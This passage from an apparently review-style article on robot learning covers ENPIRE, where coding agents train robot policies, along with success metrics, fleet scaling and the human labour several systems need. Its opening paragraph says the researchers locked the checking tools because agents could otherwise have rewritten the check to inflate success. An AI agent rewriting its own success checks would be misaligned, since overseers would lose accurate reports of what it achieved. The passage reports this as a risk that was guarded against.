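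Once a person had assessed these tools, the agents could no longer change them. Otherwise the agents, which had wide freedom to rewrite the training code, could easily have raised the success rate by rewriting the check. The policy could still exploit a weakness in the check. Any false positives would have raised both the reward and the success rate the agents were trying to improve, and the agents had no other measure of success that could have revealed the problem.

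### What the 99% success rate measures

Xiao and colleagues report that the agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on real tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counts as successful if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of tries, which was eight. If the tries were independent and each had a probability $p$ of success, the overall rate would be

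$$1 - (1-p)^8,$$

and a $p$ of only 44% would be enough to reach 99%.

The 99% success rate allows repeated tries, and these are not independent, because the robot observes each failure before it tries again. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of what makes a robot reliable. This is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but the measure is less suitable for tasks where one bad try ruins the material. The figure is also hard to compare with success rates from other projects, most of which allow no repeated tries.

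For pins, the goal was 50 successes in a row, but even a run that long is compatible with a true success rate of around 94%.

Xiao and colleagues found that agents had problems on real hardware that they didn't have in simulation. They compared Codex (GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). For the Push-T task, the agents wrote control programs by trial and error instead of training a neural network. All three solved it in simulation, where Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The researchers attributed this to friction, contact and small differences between machines, which vary from one attempt to the next and make it hard for an agent to tell whether a change to the program helped. In later tasks, they encouraged the agents to combine such programs with trained networks.

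### From one station to eight

When Xiao and colleagues added stations, the agents tried different ideas in parallel and copied the best ones from each other through a shared code repository. The table gives the approximate time to reach the target success rate. The last two columns give this time multiplied by the number of stations.

| Task | Time with one station | Time with eight | Station-hours with one | Station-hours with eight |
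|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 5 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | 40 minutes | Over 1.5 | 5.3 |

Using eight times as many stations made the work a little over twice as fast, so total station time roughly tripled. This was partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's results, which left the robots idle. The amount of text the agents processed also grew faster than the number of stations, especially between four and eight stations.

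Another likely reason is that a few ideas produced most of the progress. In one run with pins, the team of agents tried dozens of ideas. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations while it practised raised the average success rate by 10.8 points, while adjusting the amount of data per training step added only 0.9. With more stations, the agents find the most useful ideas sooner, but then have less left to gain.

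A laboratory that needs a policy the same day may find this tradeoff worthwhile. The experiment offers more limited evidence about scaling, because the robots reached the target on both tasks within hours. It measured how quickly a fleet finds a good training method for a narrow task, not whether robots keep improving over months of practice. The earlier grasping experiments lasted longer, and their failure rate was still falling after hundreds of thousands of attempts, but those robots learned only to pick things up.

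### The human work that remains

The table compares the work people did in five systems. Two appeared in earlier sections: the human-in-the-loop training for fitting memory cards into their slots, and Robometer's practice runs on a real arm.

| System | Demonstrations | Outcome labels | Resets | Interventions | Verification and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop training | 20 to 30 per task | About 1,200 images per task | By script or by hand | Frequent at first, then fewer | An operator watches and adds images of the detector's mistakes |
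| Robometer on a real arm | Needed earlier, for the reward model | None in practice; earlier teams' records in the training data | By hand | None | Researchers inspected ten recordings from each data source |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | A large collection shared by all block tasks | None | By hand, only when needed | Operator can end an attempt | One operator for two to four stations |
| Amin and colleagues | Some for each task, plus tens of thousands of hours for general training | One per attempt | By hand | None for T-shirts and shorts; in 360 of 960 box attempts per round | Raters judge test attempts on several measures |
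| Xiao and colleagues | Human recordings available for some training methods | A few minutes of labelled video per task | By program | None while agents improve the policy | A person sets the standard for each check and assesses the tools |

Sceptics can use this table to argue that the new methods move human labour instead of removing it, since every row includes some human work. When a method needs no labels during practice, people have usually supplied demonstrations, labelled examples or outcome records beforehand. People also have to run and repair the robots. Xiao and colleagues thank five people for operating the fleet, and Amin and colleagues thank their robot operators and technicians.

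The objection is strongest when a person has to be in the room anyway. If a robot makes 960 attempts, and a person spends ten seconds judging each one and 30 seconds putting the objects back, the judging takes 2.7 hours and the resets take 8. A perfect reward model would save only a quarter of that work. It might save even less in practice, because someone resetting the scene can often tell at a glance whether the attempt succeeded.

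Automatic rewards therefore save the most work when resets are also rare, as in the block-pushing experiments, or automatic, as in ENPIRE.

### Sharing the cost across tasks

Defenders of the approach reply that preparation happens once, while people would have to label attempts for as long as robots practise. Let $F$ be the hours spent on preparation that all tasks share, $K$ the number of tasks, $s$ the hours of set-up for each task, $n$ the number of attempts per task and $\ell$ the hours needed to judge one attempt by hand. A reward model then saves work if

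$$\frac{F}{K} + s < n\ell.$$

For RoboReward, people scored 9,337 attempts, so $F$ is about 156 hours if each score took a minute. If the reward model replaces 2.7 hours of judging per task, as in the example above, and individual tasks need no set-up, it would start to save work after 58 tasks. If developers also labelled 512 attempts per task to check for wrong-object failures before training, set-up would take 1.4 hours per task, and saving work would take about 125 tasks.

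These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and they leave out the cost of demonstrations and computing, which would raise the number of tasks needed. But reusing RoboArena's labels for RoboReward cost little extra, because evaluators had already scored those attempts to compare robot policies. When a team releases its reward model, as Schroeder and colleagues did, the tasks can also be spread over many laboratories, and a hundred is not many for a whole field.

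It is less certain that one model would work well enough on all of these tasks. Lee and colleagues trained policies on a real arm for two tasks, and Schroeder and colleagues did so for five. Most of the 40 tasks in the SOLE-R1 test were simulated, and its policies succeeded less than half the time on 16 of them. People would have to judge attempts at such tasks by hand or prepare a separate check, which again adds human work for each task.

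Systems also differ in how widely the preparation can be shared. Xiao and colleagues describe the human effort in ENPIRE as needed only once, in the sense that all robots and training runs for a task can use the same check. A new task needs new recordings and a new check. Some knowledge did carry over between tasks. After the work on pins, the agents summarized what they had learned, and other agents used the summary to reach a high success rate at inserting graphics cards into a computer's motherboard. The summary contained advice about training, so it could shorten the search for a good method, but people still had to define success for the new task.

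The model built from the block-pushing demonstrations could also reward a robot for pushing a banana. The new task required eight hours of practice with an operator nearby, but no new labels or demonstrations. This supports the reply that the preparation work can be shared across tasks, though only for this one change of task.
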